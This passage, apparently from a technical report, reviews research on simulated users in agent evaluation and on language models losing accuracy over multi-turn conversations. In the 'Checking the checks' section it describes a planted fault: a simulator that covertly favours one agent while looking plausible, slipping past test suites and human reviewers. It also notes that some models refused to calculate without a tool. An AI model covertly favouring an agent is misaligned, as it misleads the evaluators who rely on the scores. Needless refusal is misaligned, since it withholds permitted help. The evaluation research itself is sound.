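Even a perfect simulator would have some calibration error. Two groups of people also get somewhat different results by chance, and these differences don't cancel out because the measure ignores their signs. A simulator's calibration error therefore needs to be compared with the error between groups of people, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues put at 8.1 points.

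### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues combine behaviour, calibration and survey answers into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. For each behavioural feature, they take the simulator's value *M* and the people's value *H* and calculate:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

Equal values give 100. For polite wording, GPT-4o's 49.0 per cent and the people's 15.3 give 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. The average over a dimension's features is that dimension's score, D1 to D4. The index is then:

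USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

ECE is the calibration error expressed as a fraction, so 8.1 points becomes 0.081. Eval measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's answers about the same task, where 100 is a perfect match.

| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Survey | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
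| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4 | 73.5 | 56.0 | 43.6 | 68.8 | 0.086 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.101 | 61.7 |

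DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 simulators, at 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, which reached 74.7. The study predates the strongest models of late 2026, but its results give no reason to expect those models to simulate customers better just because they are better at other tasks.

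The index is of limited use for choosing a simulator because it gives equal weight to components that matter for different purposes. Gemini 2.5 Flash has one of the lower index scores, yet its calibration error is 0.086, almost as small as the error between groups of people. An airline that only wants to predict its completion rate would do better with Gemini 2.5 Flash than with DeepSeek, but DeepSeek is the better choice for a designer who needs realistic behaviour to see how customers react to a confusing message. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the components separately.

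The researchers also tried to repair a simulator by rewriting its prompt. They instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to real users' 11 per cent. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from real users' 6 per cent. The calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

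### When participants and the automatic grader disagree

The survey asked participants whether the agent had completed their task, and their answers often contradicted τ-bench's automatic grader. Participants said the agent had succeeded in 70.6 per cent of the runs the grader failed, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33 per cent of the runs the grader passed. The grader passed 63.6 per cent of the 495 runs, so participants disagreed with it on about 127 of 180 failures and 104 of 315 passes, or nearly half of all runs.

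Not all of these disagreements are grader errors. A participant who reads that a refund has gone through may not notice that it went to the wrong card. Correct refusals probably account for some of the others, since the grader passes them but a customer may not regard a refusal as success. Zhu and colleagues had also already shown that some of the tasks are broken. That affects the absolute figures more than the comparison between people and simulators, because both had the same tasks and grader.

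Simulators can't replace the participants here either. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall performance higher than people did, by 18 per cent of the scale, but was slightly stricter in judging whether the task was complete.

The participants were role-playing, which limits the whole study. None of them needed to return the air purifier, and they had to pursue the brief's goal even if they would have settled for something else. When a participant misread the brief, the grader counted a failure. Real customers have no brief to misread, so they may do better than 63.6 per cent. They may also do worse, because Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a language model to screen out conversations with careless role-play, and an airline has to serve careless customers too. The human results also come from a single agent and mostly native English speakers. The "error reaction" dimension counts frustrated or accusing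 words anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent had just made an error.

### Four countries and two dialects

Seshadri and colleagues had published a similar comparison two months earlier, in January 2026, with more varied participants and fewer tasks. They first changed only the simulator, keeping GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated user, 67.8 with GPT-4o, 71.3 with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the simulator can therefore move an agent's score by almost 9 points, enough to reorder a leaderboard.

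The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most of the groups defined by country, dialect and age. Each person did four tasks from a set of 18, which had three tasks at each of six difficulty levels. A task's level was the number of times, from zero to five, that GPT-4o had succeeded at it in five runs with a simulated user.

The agent succeeded in 45.2 per cent of runs with the American participants and 50 per cent with the simulator. These overall rates differ by only 4.8 points, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with people.

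Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably an artefact. Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to measure the simulator's success rate. A task that the agent normally solves one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs and being placed in the 0 per cent group. Fresh runs with the same simulator would have scored above zero in that group too. Zhou, Sun and colleagues reduce this problem by sorting tasks by the average over all their simulators.

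Chance in the sorting can't explain the differences between groups of people, because Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated results. In the United States they recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary:

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
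|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |

The difference between dialects remained after statistical adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, though that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Race and dialect coincide in this design, so the study can't separate their effects. Participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43.5 and 46.2 per cent, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

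A simulated airline customer can therefore be a fair stand-in for some customers and a poor one for others. Telling the simulator whom to imitate doesn't reliably help. When Seshadri and colleagues gave it a typical name and a city, the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria.

They also classified 45 failed runs with people and 45 with the simulator by who was at fault. The user alone was at fault in 62.2 per cent of the failures with people and 40.0 per cent of those with the simulator. A team that reads only simulated failures will spend its time correcting the agent's tool calls and may never learn that customers misunderstand the agent's questions.

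### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies found that simulators were much more polite than people, and that the agent did better on average with most or all of the general-purpose simulators they compared than with people. They also found that a new prompt can improve one measurement while worsening another.

The success rates with people, 63.6 and 45.2 per cent, aren't comparable because the studies used different agents and mixes of tasks. Their findings on message length also differ. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found simulators too wordy, while Seshadri and colleagues counted 13.4 words per message for the simulator and about 12.5 for Americans.

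The more important difference is in calibration error, which was 9.6 points in one study and 15.1 in the other, with GPT-4o playing the user in both. The 9.6 is barely above the 8.1 points between groups of people, so in that study GPT-4o predicted the agent's success almost as well as another group of people would have. Seshadri and colleagues give no such baseline, so we can't tell how much of their 15.1 points is ordinary variation between people. The evidence that simulators behave unlike people is therefore stronger than the evidence that they always predict results badly.

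### What simulators can establish

Simulated users can be useful even when they are unrealistic. If an airline's agent misreads the clock, any simulated customer who asks for a change within the 24-hour limit can expose the fault, however polite that customer is. The airline can then fix the fault, run the same 100 simulated customers again that night and check whether the failures are gone. It can also repeat a rare situation hundreds of times, which it could never do with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues defend simulators for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons of models, despite the problems they found.

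A pass shows that the agent can handle the way that simulator gives information and reacts to mistakes. An agent that fails with an easy simulated customer may still succeed with a difficult real one, since the agent in the four-country study completed nearly a third of the hardest tasks with Americans. Finding out what went wrong in a failed run requires reading the trajectory.

Most evaluators want to know which of several agents is best, and a simulator that inflates every agent's score equally would still rank them correctly. Neither study could check whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each tested only one agent with people. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues have some evidence from real sessions with nine agents. They used a language model to judge how often users accepted the work or asked for corrections, ranked the agents on that basis, and compared the ranking with the one from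 simulated sessions. The best of six simulators reached a rank correlation of 0.67, or about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. Another reached 0.44, or about 26 pairs. These correlations are high enough to drop the weakest agents, but not to choose between the top two.

Results from simulated users are not evidence of how real people will fare in settings where no one has checked that the two match. In one medical trial, simulated patients failed to predict real patients' results.

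### Checking the checks

Researchers have built several suites of measurements to judge whether a simulator is good enough. In November 2026, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested four of them by planting faults. They replayed real sessions with a normal simulator and again with one they had spoiled in one of ten ways, such as changing its goal, switching its language or telling it to approve broken work. A suite counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its measurements reliably gave the spoiled version a lower score.

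The SimulatorArena and SWE-Together suites each detected six of the ten faults, and VISTA detected five. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none, but this is limited evidence against the index because the test left out its calibration and survey components, and the sessions were about building apps and documents rather than customer service.

All four missed a simulator that favoured a chosen agent. The simulator excused that agent's errors, accepted imperfect work and gave warmer feedback, but kept the user's goal, requirements and style, so each conversation looked plausible. People also found the bias hard to spot. When they compared pairs of conversations, they picked out the biased one 53 per cent of the time, counting "unsure" as half correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

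The fault matters because language models used as judges tend to rate their own output more highly. A simulated customer may have a similar bias towards an agent that runs on the same model, as GLM-5.2-FP8 did for both roles in J-tau's default set-up. J-tau's results show no sign of this bias in the shop, where the simulator spoiled more of GLM's runs than of Qwen's.

Some measurements gave higher scores to simulators that behaved badly. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 sessions to compare normal simulators with ones that approved broken work. VISTA's best measurement scored the normal simulators higher in only 1 per cent of the samples. VISTA measures whether a simulated user stays consistent with its profile, and a user who accepts everything has few occasions to contradict it.

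Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built their own suite, which detected all ten faults. They designed it in response to these gaps, so the perfect score is weak evidence that it would detect faults they didn't think of. It detects favouritism by comparing the simulator's ranking of agents with one from real users, which an airline won't have until it has tested some of the agents with people.

### Simulate broadly, then check with people

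Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and level of difficulty. For the airline, this could work as follows:

1. Run every task several times with at least two simulators from different developers, neither of them the model behind an agent under test. If the order of the agents changes with the simulator, treat them as tied for now.
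2. Read the failed runs and a sample of the passes. Count the runs in which the simulator broke its brief, repair the brief and repeat them.
3. Sort the tasks into easy, moderate and hard by their average success over all simulators and agents. Use fresh runs for the comparison with people.
4. Draw 20 tasks at random from each group, and make sure that they include changes, cancellations and correct refusals.
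5. Recruit people who resemble the airline's customers in age, dialect and experience with chat assistants. Have three people do each task with each of the two leading agents, and don't give anyone the same task twice. That is 360 conversations, or about 60 hours at ten minutes each.
6. Calculate the success rates and the calibration error for each agent, weighting the groups by their share of all tasks. Look at each kind of customer separately as well.
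7. Report the results with simulators and with people side by side, and state whether the order of the agents stayed the same.

Each agent has 60 conversations with people in each difficulty group, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points. The airline can detect a gap like the one Zhou, Sun and colleagues found with the most lenient simulators, but not a five-point difference between two good agents. If it needs to measure a difference that small, it should use its remaining hours of human testing on those two agents and use simulators for everything else.

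## The same task in one message and over several

A simulated customer who reveals her purchase time only when asked makes an agent's job harder, but the agent also has to use tools and follow the airline's rules, so it's hard to tell what caused a failure. To isolate the effect of missing information, an evaluator can keep the task the same and change only whether the facts arrive all in one message or a few at a time. Laban and Hayashi (2025) did this with 15 language models in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, and all of them did much worse when the facts came in pieces. The paper won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*, which also provides the code.

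### Cutting an instruction into pieces

The method starts with complete instructions from existing single-turn benchmarks. One is a school maths problem about how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Since 8 melt each hour, Jay gains 12 an hour and needs 60 / 12 = 5 hours.

Laban and Hayashi cut this problem into five pieces, which they call shards:

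1. Jay wants to know how long it will take to get ready for a snowball fight.
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The first piece always gives the goal, and the others must make sense in any order. A model that answers after the fourth piece will output 3 hours, and it has to discard that answer when it receives the piece about melting.

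GPT-4o cut each instruction into pieces and reworded them. The researchers then recombined the pieces in a single message, both in order and shuffled, and discarded any instruction on which the score fell below 80 per cent of the original. They checked the rest by hand.

In the conversations, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has access to all the pieces and reveals at most one per turn, choosing the one that fits best at that moment and rephrasing it. A program marks each complete answer the model gives. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out, so the model may get several attempts. The model is not told that more information is coming. Laban and Hayashi read 200 of these conversations and found that errors by the simulator or the other automatic parts had disadvantaged the model in about 2 per cent of them.

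They compared five types of conversation:

- Full: the original instruction in one message.
- Concat: all the pieces in one message, as a list.
- Sharded: one piece per turn.
- Recap: a sharded conversation, then a final message that repeats every piece.
- Snowball (no relation to Jay's): each turn adds one piece and repeats all the earlier ones.

Concat is the control. The cutting changes the wording of the problem as well as its delivery, and a poor rewording could lower the score on its own. Concat has the new wording without the delay, so the total loss splits into two parts, as *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) sets out:

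full − sharded = (full − concat) + (concat − sharded)

When a task is split into pieces and given over several turns, the change in score comes partly from the rewording and partly from spreading the pieces out. The choice of baseline can decide whether there is a loss at all. In *SCB* (2026), a test of models that listen and speak, GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0 per cent with the original wording, 81.6 with all the pieces in one message and 76.6 with one piece per turn. The score over several turns was therefore 6.6 points higher than with the original wording, but 5.0 points lower than with all the pieces in one message.

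### How much the models lost

The main experiment used 600 instructions from six tasks, with ten runs of each instruction for every model in the full, concat and sharded types. That came to more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score on the original instructions. These are its results:

| Task | Full | Concat | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
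| Write a database query | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Call the right tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Solve a school maths problem | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Write a caption for a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summarise about 20 documents, with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models, concat scores averaged 95.1 per cent of full scores, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Strong and weak models lost about the same share of their scores. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before replying, did no better than the others.

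Laban and Hayashi give three figures for the size of the drop. Their introduction gives round averages of 90 and 65 per cent, a difference of 25 points, which is hard to reconcile with the detailed results, where the averages over all six tasks are about 67 and 40. The abstract gives a proportional loss of 39 per cent. They divided each model's sharded score on each task by its full score and averaged the results, which gives 61 per cent. The caption of their opening figure gives 35 per cent without showing a calculation. This may be a difference in points, because the average on the four tasks that they mark as simply right or wrong falls from about 84 to 49. The 39 per cent is the best figure to quote because a reader can recalculate it.

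Laban and Hayashi split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on them. Both models already performed worse when an instruction came in two pieces, and splitting it further made little difference.

The kind of task matters more. When a user sent a German document for translation two sentences at a time, neither model did any worse, because later sentences hardly affect the translation of earlier ones. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, the model answering questions without a document search scored only 1.5 points lower when the pieces came over several turns. The large losses occur when a new fact can overturn the whole answer, as the melting does for Jay and the purchase time for Ines.

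### Average, aptitude and unreliability

Language models choose their words partly at random, so ten runs of one instruction can give ten different scores. For runs with scores *S*₁ to *S*ₙ, each between 0 and 100, Laban and Hayashi define three measures:

average performance *P* = (*S*₁ + … + *S*ₙ) / *n*

aptitude *A* = the 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability *U* = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

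Aptitude is a model's 90th percentile score across repeated runs, and unreliability is the gap between its 90th and 10th percentile scores. If a model solves Jay's problem in six runs out of ten, its average is 60. Its 90th percentile is 100 and its 10th percentile is 0, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 100.

The measures are calculated for each instruction and then averaged. Laban and Hayashi illustrate this with ten instructions, each run ten times, on which a model falls from 90 to 60 per cent. The fall can come about in very different ways:

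| Result over ten instructions | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: nine always solved, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Sharded, ability lost: six always solved, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Sharded, consistency lost: nine solved in six or seven runs each, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The real results were closer to the last row. Moving from full to sharded instructions lowered aptitude by 16 per cent on average and raised unreliability by 112 per cent. When a model received one piece per turn, its scores on good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

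These measures are rather coarse for tasks marked right or wrong. A model that succeeds in two runs out of ten and one that succeeds in eight both get an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. High aptitude means only that the model can solve the problem sometimes. That is useful to a developer because it suggests the model has a skill it could be made to use more reliably, but a customer who has one conversation with the airline can expect only the average success rate.

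Lowering the randomness of a model's replies helps much less in sharded conversations than with full instructions. Developers control randomness with a setting called temperature, which was 1 in the main experiment. At 0, where the model nearly always picks its most likely next word, GPT-4o's unreliability on full instructions fell from 17.8 to 2.8. In sharded conversations it fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, or to 29.7 when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. GPT-4o-mini didn't improve in sharded conversations until the user's temperature was lowered too. Replies still vary slightly at 0, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

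### Four proposed causes

Laban and Hayashi found that the model behaviour most clearly associated with low scores in their conversations was answering too early. In the code and maths conversations, models averaged 30.9 when they made their first complete attempt in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they made it in the last fifth. A model that answers early has to make up the details the user hasn't given yet.

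The model then tends to build on its earlier answer instead of starting again. Successive attempts grew longer, and the final ones were 20 to 300 per cent longer than answers to the same instructions given in one message. Even the correct programs were longer, at 850 characters compared with 668, which suggests that they still contained remnants of earlier guesses.

Models also neglected the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at every turn. By the eighth turn, 20 per cent of citations were to documents from that turn, and 8 per cent were to documents from the second or third.

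The last habit is writing long replies, which can contain more assumptions that the model may later treat as the user's requirements. On five of the six tasks, the conversations with the shortest replies scored higher than those with the longest. On the code task, the scores were 55.3 and 42.5.

These are correlations with other possible explanations. For example, a model may write more because it is already confused. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of earlier replies by experiment. They took 2,973 finished conversations from the same benchmark, kept the user's messages and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". The model then wrote a new final answer.

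Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, about a seventh of the loss measured for the same five models. They rose by 22.3 points in the tool-calling task but fell by 13.3 in the code task, perhaps because the deleted replies there contained useful drafts. On the tasks marked right or wrong, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

Some of those failures would have turned into successes on any second attempt, so Li and colleagues took 40 conversations in which Qwen3-14B had done badly and had it answer again both with and without its old replies. It scored 35.8 points higher without them. A model's earlier replies can mislead it, but deleting all of them also discards good work. Li and colleagues found no simple rule for which replies to delete. For instance, how close a reply was to the end of the conversation made almost no difference.

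### Repeating what the user said

If the model loses track of the user's facts, an obvious remedy is to repeat them. The recap and snowball conversations test this on the four tasks marked right or wrong:

| Model | Full | Concat | Sharded | Recap | Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

The final recap recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss, but a real product couldn't easily use it because the software would have to predict which message will be the user's last. Repeating everything at each turn is practical, but it recovered only 18 per cent of the loss for GPT-4o and 31 per cent for GPT-4o-mini.

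In a recap conversation, the last message contains every piece, just as the single concat message does. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower with the recap than with concat, so the earlier turns continued to hurt its performance even after it had all the information. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation.

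### Is the simulated user to blame?

Suppose the model tells Jay that he needs 3 hours. A real Jay might reply, "No, you've forgotten that they melt." The simulated Jay mentions the melting as if adding a detail, and the model may take this as approval of its answer so far. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) base their objection on this behaviour in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that an early guess is a sensible response to an incomplete request, because developers train models to be helpful and people dislike endless questions. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between what the user means and how the model reads it, which they say neither larger models nor better training alone can fix.

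Their remedy is a second language model, the mediator, which reads the conversation so far and writes one complete request in the user's name. The assistant answers that request. The mediator works from a short list of rules, which another model derived by comparing failed conversations with successful single messages for five instructions per task. One rule is to take numbers and details only from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's. Liu and colleagues tested the mediator on the four tasks marked right or wrong, with the pieces in a more logical order:

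| Model | Full | Sharded | Sharded with mediator | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

(Liu and colleagues print 92.7 as GPT-5.2's full score, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

Simpler aids helped only slightly. For GPT-4o-mini, a summary of the conversation raised the sharded score from 53.6 to 54.7, and a memory system that stores facts about the user raised it to 56.5. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to be the main problem.

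The recovery is impressive, but I would read it differently from Liu and colleagues' account, and the difference matters.

The mediator had only the transcript, so every fact the assistant needed was already in the conversation. The assistant's failure to use those facts is a weakness in the model, even if a more talkative user would have hidden it. The mediator also removed the assistant's earlier replies, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of clearer wording from the benefit of removing those replies. The mediator's rules came from conversations with the same simulated user it then had to interpret.

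Liu and colleagues didn't test the objection directly with a simulated user who corrects wrong answers. Their argument is a good reason not to treat 39 per cent as a forecast for real customers, who can object to a wrong answer if they notice it. But it doesn't account for the whole loss, since about 40 per cent of it remained even with the mediator.

### Training a model to wait

If better training couldn't close the gap, the method that Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, describe should have failed. It changes the model and leaves the user as passive as before. The training has two stages:

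1. The model learns from example conversations to hold back while information is missing, to ask for a specific fact once it can tell what it needs, and to answer only when it has everything.
2. Two copies of the model work on the same problem. The "teacher" gets all the pieces in one message, while the "student" gets them one at a time and writes its own replies along the way. Training then adjusts the student so that its final answer resembles the teacher's.

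A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The second stage compares these probabilities at each of the *n* tokens in the teacher's answer and minimises the average difference:

loss = (1/*n*) × Σ JS(*teacher's probabilities*, *student's probabilities*)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The method doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher, because the same model already does well when it gets the whole task in one message.

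The results on school maths problems were:

| Model | Concat, before training | Sharded, before | Sharded, after | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4-14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% |

The experiment also provides better evidence about premature answers than the correlations did. For Llama-3.1-8B, learning to wait and ask raised the sharded score from 44.7 to 55.6, and the second stage added the other 16 points. Answering too early therefore accounts for part of the loss, but a model that waits can still get the final answer wrong.

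All five models are small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and nobody has shown that the method works as well on a frontier model. The smallest model's gains came with a drop in its concat score, from 60.2 to 52.6. The test had only about 100 maths problems. The trained models also did much better on database queries and tool calls, but only after a little extra training on each. The simulated user never revised what it had said, although in a small extra test Llama-3.1-8B did about as well with a user who gave false values and corrected them later.

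### The gap in 2026

The most direct recent measurement comes from Li and colleagues, who ran all six of the original tasks on five models at a temperature of 0:

| Model | Full minus sharded, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

Much of the apparent improvement from the 25-point loss in 2025 to GPT-5.6 Luna's 13.7 points comes from the different set-up, since GPT-4o is in both studies and lost about 28 points in the first and 19.3 in the second. Within the newer study, GPT-5.6 Luna's loss is about 30 per cent smaller than GPT-4o's, which is real progress but modest compared with how much models have improved at other things over the same period. Grok 4.5 had the highest full score but not the smallest loss, so a buyer can't infer one from the other.

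The size of the loss also depends a lot on which tasks are included. GPT-5.2 lost about 43 points in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which left out the two tasks where point losses tend to be small.

Other recent benchmarks also show that strong models struggle over several turns, but they measure something slightly different. In *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), a simulated user opens with a vague request, such as asking when the big game is, and reveals the sport and the team if the agent asks. The user then makes two follow-up requests. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of nine models, fulfilled 69.6 per cent of the requests, but it fulfilled all three in only 39.8 per cent of the conversations.

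The lower figure doesn't show that the model gets worse over a conversation, because three independent requests with a 69.6 per cent chance each would all succeed only 34 per cent of the time. The success rates by position are more informative. Claude Opus 4.8 fulfilled 74.7 per cent of opening requests, 65.4 per cent of first follow-ups and 68.6 per cent of second ones, and all nine models did worse on both follow-ups than on the opening request. Part of this drop may come from the grading. The language model that graded each request saw only that request's tool results, so it could mark an answer as unsupported when the agent had correctly reused something it had looked up earlier. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge the problem and don't know how much of the drop it explains. They also have no version with the complete request in one message, so their results can't measure the gap between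 one message and several.

*CypherTurn* (2026) shows how errors carry over from one question to the next. Its users explore a database through a series of questions, each of which depends on the last result. When the evaluators supplied the correct earlier questions and results, Claude Opus 4.7 got 64.7 per cent of its queries right. When it had to rely on its own history, it got 40.2 per cent right, and GPT-5.5 fell similarly, from 62.5 to 40.1 per cent. After a wrong query, Claude's next one was also wrong 71 per cent of the time. But the models relying on their own history also had to discover the database's structure and keep to a single budget of actions for the whole session, so their earlier mistakes can't explain the entire drop.

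The simulated user in *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is less passive than the one Liu and colleagues criticise, since it can correct the model and point out contradictions. Nine recent models still passed only 43 to 60 per cent of the 490 scenarios. Their pass rates were 87 to 96 per cent when they had to keep track of changing facts, but averaged about 25 per cent when they had to notice that a plan no longer made sense. In one scenario, a beginner's stock-keeping spreadsheet gradually acquires barcode scanning, live updates across several shops and demand forecasting, and the user then asks for a timetable to build it all in a couple of months. The model should say that this is no longer realistic, but the one in the example wrote a timetable.

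Chen, Li and colleagues took scenarios that models consistently failed and put all the user's facts into one prompt. The models then passed a substantial share, so they could spot the conflict when they saw everything together. But the researchers chose these scenarios because they are difficult, so the pass rates don't measure how often ordinary conversations fail. Reminders to track the user's requirements, summaries of the conversation and a chance to self-correct each helped some models, but none raised the overall pass rate by more than 0.6 per cent.

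None of these studies includes the strongest models of December 2026, so the size of the gap for those models is unknown. An airline can measure it for its own cases with little work. Cutting 100 instructions into pieces took Laban and Hayashi about three hours by hand. The airline could then run each case ten times in each of three forms: the full instruction, all the pieces in one message, and one piece per turn. If the agent scores much lower with one piece per turn than with all the pieces in one message, the airline can change the agent's instructions and run the same cases again.

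## How conversation itself lowers accuracy

When facts arrive in pieces, a model that answers early has to guess the missing ones. Models also do worse in conversation when they already have all the facts. The role of a friendly assistant, a user's doubts, an abandoned request or an interruption can each cause a model to fail a task that it does correctly when given the task by itself.

### The same sum inside a travel enquiry

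Qwen3 30B correctly solved a hotel pricing problem on its own but got it wrong when the same question came at the end of a chat. In the problem, six people book a hotel for two nights. Two take single rooms at £40 each a night, and the other four share two double rooms at £75 each a night. One of those four arrives a day late, but this doesn't change the price because the hotel charges by the room. The total is therefore 2 × 2 × £40 + 2 × 2 × £75 = £460. In the chat, the model first gave a total of £330, then listed charges that it added up to £305, and then returned to £330 on the basis of a booking confirmation that did not exist.

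The example comes from *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026), which presents 800 problems both on their own and within a dialogue. The problems cover eight tasks, with 100 problems each, such as pricing train tickets, finding the last train that arrives before sunset, and working out the distance from a hotel to a restaurant. The standalone version consists of the question and the data. In the dialogue version, the model has instructions to act as a travel assistant for Cambridge, the data appears as the results of earlier tool calls, and the model answers only the last message. None of its tools can do the calculation.

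The earlier assistant messages come from templates, so the model has no wrong guesses of its own to build on, as it did in Laban and Hayashi's conversations. Most answers are simply right or wrong. For distances and train intervals, the score depends on the size of the error:

score = 1 / (1 + error / *k*)

Here *k* is 500 metres or 5 minutes, so a distance that is 500 metres out earns half marks.

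All eight models did worse in dialogue. Kartáč and colleagues added a ninth model to the version published in July 2026, and report a consistent gap there too. To find the cause, they added features of the dialogue to the standalone problem and removed features from the dialogue. These are the average scores over the eight tasks, out of 100, for the smallest model and for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest average in dialogue:

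| Version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 94 | 88 |
| Standalone, with the assistant's role | 91 | 78 |
| Standalone, with earlier turns | 75 | 70 |
| Dialogue | 78 | 37 |
| Dialogue, without the unused subjects and their tools | 84 | 50 |
| Dialogue, without any tools | 78 | 51 |
| Dialogue, without tools and with all requests in one message | 84 | 72 |
| Dialogue, with an instruction to take more time to think | 83 | 54 |

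The earlier turns lower accuracy the most. Adding them to the standalone problem lowered Claude's score by about 20 points, although nearly half of that drop came from one task, listing the restaurants open at a given time. The one-message version also has no tools, so it is fairest to compare it with the row above. Putting everything in one message raised Qwen3 4B's score by 21 points and Claude's by 6.

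Removing the tools often raised scores, but it did not change Claude's average. Kartáč and colleagues can't tell whether the tool descriptions lower scores because they lengthen the text or because the model has to choose between calling a tool and replying. Some models refused to calculate a distance, citing the lack of a tool, though they never needed one in the standalone version. Removing only the unused subjects and their tools raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

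The role is a two-sentence instruction to act as a friendly, polite travel assistant. Adding it significantly lowered the scores of about half the models. It cut Qwen3 4B's accuracy at finding the last train before sunset from 95 to 29 per cent.

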